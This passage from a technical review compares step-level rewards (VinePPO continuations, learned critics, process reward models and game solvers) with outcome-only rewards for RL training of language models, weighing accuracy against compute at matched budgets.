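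If the cuts stay a fixed distance apart, doubling the length of a solution quadruples the computation, because the solution needs twice as many continuations and each is twice as long on average. If an agent edits files or a database, the trainer also has to restore them to their state at each cut.

### VinePPO's results

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with GRPO and with PPO, which trains a value network to predict success. For VinePPO, they sampled nine continuations at each reasoning step. All methods started from models already fine-tuned on worked solutions. The table gives accuracy on competition problems and average time per update.

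| Model | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO | Seconds per update, PPO | Seconds per update, VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% | 80 | 380 |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% | 312 | 583 |

All methods trained on 64 solutions per question, but VinePPO also had to generate its continuations. Even so, VinePPO brought the 7-billion-parameter model to PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time, because it needed 2.8 times fewer updates. For the smaller model, the paper reports a third of the time and nine times fewer updates. These figures aren't quite consistent, since nine times fewer updates that each take 4.75 times as long would take about half the time.

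PPO does worse partly because its value network is poor. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors of estimates made from sampled continuations shrank.

The smaller model improved from 19.9% with one continuation per step to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. The extra sampling saved at least as much training time as it took.

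### Giving every method the same budget

Singh and colleagues (November 2026) came to the opposite conclusion in their matched-compute study. The study comprises 1,668 training runs on six models, four of which they used to test step rewards. They recorded the hypotheses and main comparisons of each study in advance, but in their own files rather than a public registry.

The experiments measured two budgets. The token budget counts everything the model generates in training, including continuations. The time budget counts the GPU time for every stage of training but excludes evaluation. For the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the token budget was 12.25 million, chosen so that training with four continuations per cut would complete about 50 updates. The same token budget allowed 584 updates with the outcome reward alone.

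| What the two methods have in common | Step reward's accuracy minus outcome reward's |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |

The step reward improves each update slightly, but not nearly enough to make up for allowing far fewer updates in the same training time. It did better than the outcome reward after an equal number of updates. Neither that comparison nor the one at equal training time was planned in advance, but at equal training time the outcome reward led with all twelve random seeds.

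An update with the step reward used about 12 times as many tokens as one with the outcome reward but took only about 3.8 times as long (9.8 seconds versus 2.6). The gap in time is smaller because an inference engine generates the continuations in large batches and the model never trains on them.

The loss at equal tokens also appeared on three Qwen3 models (8.0 to 10.0 points) and on grade-school problems (9.8 points). The main model's loss of 14.3 points was partly due to a tight length limit. The limit of 380 tokens cut off 73% of the untrained model's answers, so much of what the model learned early on was to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the loss was 6.6 points.

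### Fewer continuations

Sampling noise from the continuations made up only about 4% of the average squared length of an update, so Singh and colleagues could use fewer continuations without making the updates much noisier. They compared three settings on twelve new seeds.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Difference at equal updates | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
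|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

A single continuation gave about the same benefit per update as four, with much less computation, but still did worse than the outcome reward. The comparisons at equal training time stop when the step reward has used up its token budget, which might be too early for it to catch up. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another study with the 768-token limit, in which every method trained for at least as long as the outcome reward took to use its whole budget. At that point, four continuations trailed the outcome reward by 3.3 points and one continuation trailed it by 1.1. The interval for one continuation runs from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead, so that version of the step reward may be as good per hour as the outcome reward.

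### Reusing samples and learning a critic

Another way to save computation is to learn more from each sample. In a three-seed pilot, Singh and colleagues took four optimiser steps on each batch instead of one. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy with the step reward from 26.0% to 33.7% but lowered it with the outcome reward from 40.8% to 34.9%. The step reward with four steps was still seven points behind the outcome reward with one, although the two methods were nearly equal when both used four. Extra steps probably help a run that has only 50 batches and destabilise one that has hundreds.

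A variant closer to VinePPO used only the changes in value and also took four steps per batch. It trailed by 1.1 points at equal training time. Training on the continuations themselves, to avoid wasting them, trailed by 5.2 points. Each of those updates took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for the outcome reward, because the model had to process all the extra text in the compute-heavy stage of training.

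A learned critic works without sampling continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict success from the model's internal activations, and refitted it at every update. It was much less accurate than sampling, with an average squared error of 0.057 compared with 0.010 for four continuations. Always guessing the average would give about 0.076.

Crediting each segment with the change in the critic's predicted success gave a result 0.4 points below the outcome reward with the same number of tokens. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the final outcome as a baseline gave a result 0.7 points above it, though this lead appeared only at the last evaluation. Running and fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and with equal training time the two versions trailed the outcome reward by 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

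Step rewards can also harm accuracy. In another three-seed pilot, Singh and colleagues took step scores from an existing 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which needs no continuations. Accuracy fell to about 4%, whether or not they added the outcome reward. Using the same model only as a baseline did no measurable harm.

Using a small amount of extra computation to choose problems did help some models. Training on problems with a predicted success rate near one half improved one model by 1.7 points and another by 0.8 with the same number of tokens, but did not significantly improve the other four models with the same set of problems. Raising the initial learning rate improved the first two models nearly as much.

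### Why a good gradient did not mean good training

Before starting full training runs, a developer can test a step reward on a fixed batch of solutions by checking whether its update points towards higher accuracy. Singh and colleagues first removed the part of the update that could come from reweighting whole solutions, since GRPO can already produce that. They then compared the remainder with the same part of a reference gradient, which they estimated from separate continuations. The cosine between the two averaged 0.84, and it fell to about zero when they shuffled the step credit within each solution.

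By this test the step reward looks excellent, yet it did not improve training in a separate study with 32 updates for every method. There, the credit for a segment was

$$c = A + \alpha w$$

where $A$ is the group advantage, $w$ is the step credit, scaled to at most 1 in size, and $\alpha$ is its weight. With $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 1, accuracy was within three points of the outcome reward alone. With $\alpha = 5$, it was 12.4 points lower. At that weight the step credit can reach 5, while the advantage in a group of eight solutions never exceeds 2.6, so the step credit can swamp the outcome.

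The cosine stayed above 0.96 throughout the heavily weighted runs, even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. By the usual measure of divergence, the policy had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in the lightly weighted runs, and its choices had become much more random. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training optimized the reward too strongly.

A cosine compares only directions, so it doesn't measure whether an update is too large or how much computation it takes. It also describes one batch at one policy, before the optimiser rescales the update, while training consists of many updates. The reference gradient came from the same kind of continuations as the reward, so the test could not detect faults that the two share.

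A second test includes noise and cost. Let $m$ be the average inner product of the update with the gradient of expected accuracy, and $S$ the average squared length of the update. If $L$ limits how sharply the objective curves, a step of size $\eta$ has a guaranteed average gain of

$$\eta m - \tfrac{1}{2}L\eta^2 S$$

The best step size is $\eta = m/(LS)$, which gives a gain of $m^2/(2LS)$. Singh and colleagues therefore call $m^2/S$ the efficiency of an update. Noise lowers this efficiency by raising $S$ without raising $m$. With four continuations per cut, an update was 1.56 times as efficient as one from the outcome reward, but only 0.15 times as efficient per generated token.

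To predict accuracy, they assumed that a reward with an efficiency of 0.15 per token would reach the same accuracy on the full budget as the outcome reward reaches on 15% of it.

| Continuations per cut | Efficiency per token | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 27.5% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 31.9% | 29.9% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 1 | – | 41.2% |

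The test ranked the three rewards correctly and predicted large losses for all of them. But its predictions were too optimistic for all three rewards and both critics, by about one to two points on average over training. The test is therefore accurate enough to rule out a reward that takes a lot of computation, but not to confirm a gain of a point or two.

### What a direct check costs

A solver that scores a step directly doesn't need to generate any text. Yuan and colleagues timed the solvers for their three games on an ordinary processor, excluding the time spent generating moves and updating the model.

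| Game and method | Time per step | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, constraint solver | 0.065 milliseconds | 2.4 milliseconds |
| Minesweeper, exact probabilities | 0.458 milliseconds | 2.1 milliseconds |
| Sokoban, breadth-first search | 98 milliseconds | 1.13 seconds |

In the study by Singh and colleagues, generating four continuations per cut took about 7 seconds of GPU time per update, on answers of at most 380 tokens. As a rough comparison, even the slowest of the three solvers takes less time.

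The boards are small, however. The Minesweeper board has 25 cells and five mines, so there are at most 53,130 ways to place the mines, and a solver can consider all of them. The number of arrangements grows quickly with board size, as does the number of positions a Sokoban search may have to visit. Proof checks, such as those in Lean, can also be slow enough to need a time limit.

Solver-scored training also uses computation outside the solver, because the model writes four candidate moves per turn. Yuan and colleagues matched only the number of responses on the first turn (64 games with four candidates each, against 256 complete games for GRPO), so their comparison, which showed much higher success rates for solver-scored training, didn't match total compute either.

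They also trained models on the same games with VinePPO, using three continuations per state. These models did worse than those trained with GRPO in all three games and solved no Sudoku puzzles. The untrained model solved none either, so nearly all Sudoku continuations probably failed and gave no credit to any move.

Where no solver exists, step rewards again require generating text. For customer-service tasks, Yuan and colleagues had an expert model write three reference actions at every state the agent visited, and a language model then compared the agent's messages with those actions.

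### Where the negative result applies

The losses that Singh and colleagues measured come from the computation needed to sample continuations or, for the critics, to fit and run a predictor. They are weak evidence about solvers, rules or other checks that need almost no computation per step. Such checks also add information about the steps, whereas sampling continuations only applies the outcome verifier more often.

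The evidence is narrow even for continuations. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, the problems had short numerical answers, and the runs with four continuations made only about 50 updates. In a sweep of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no step reward beat the outcome reward either, but the sweep did not equalize computation across runs. The balance between generating text and updating the model could also differ on other hardware.

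Singh and colleagues also changed VinePPO, using fewer continuations, fixed cuts and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their outcome-reward runs were still improving quickly, so each lost update meant losing a lot of improvement. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 steps and went over the same questions many times. After that much repetition, another update with the outcome reward may improve the model little, and better credit assignment may help more. At the same training accuracy, their VinePPO models also scored higher on new problems than models trained with other methods, so continuations may be worth computing when good training problems are scarcer than computation.

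It is harder to predict whether step rewards would justify their computation on long agent tasks. The outcome reward worked well in this study partly because the untrained model already solved about a fifth of the test problems. On a task with dozens of turns, success may be so rare that most outcome-reward updates contain no signal, which would make step credit more valuable. But estimating that credit would also take more computation, because the continuations would be longer and more numerous, and most of them would fail too.
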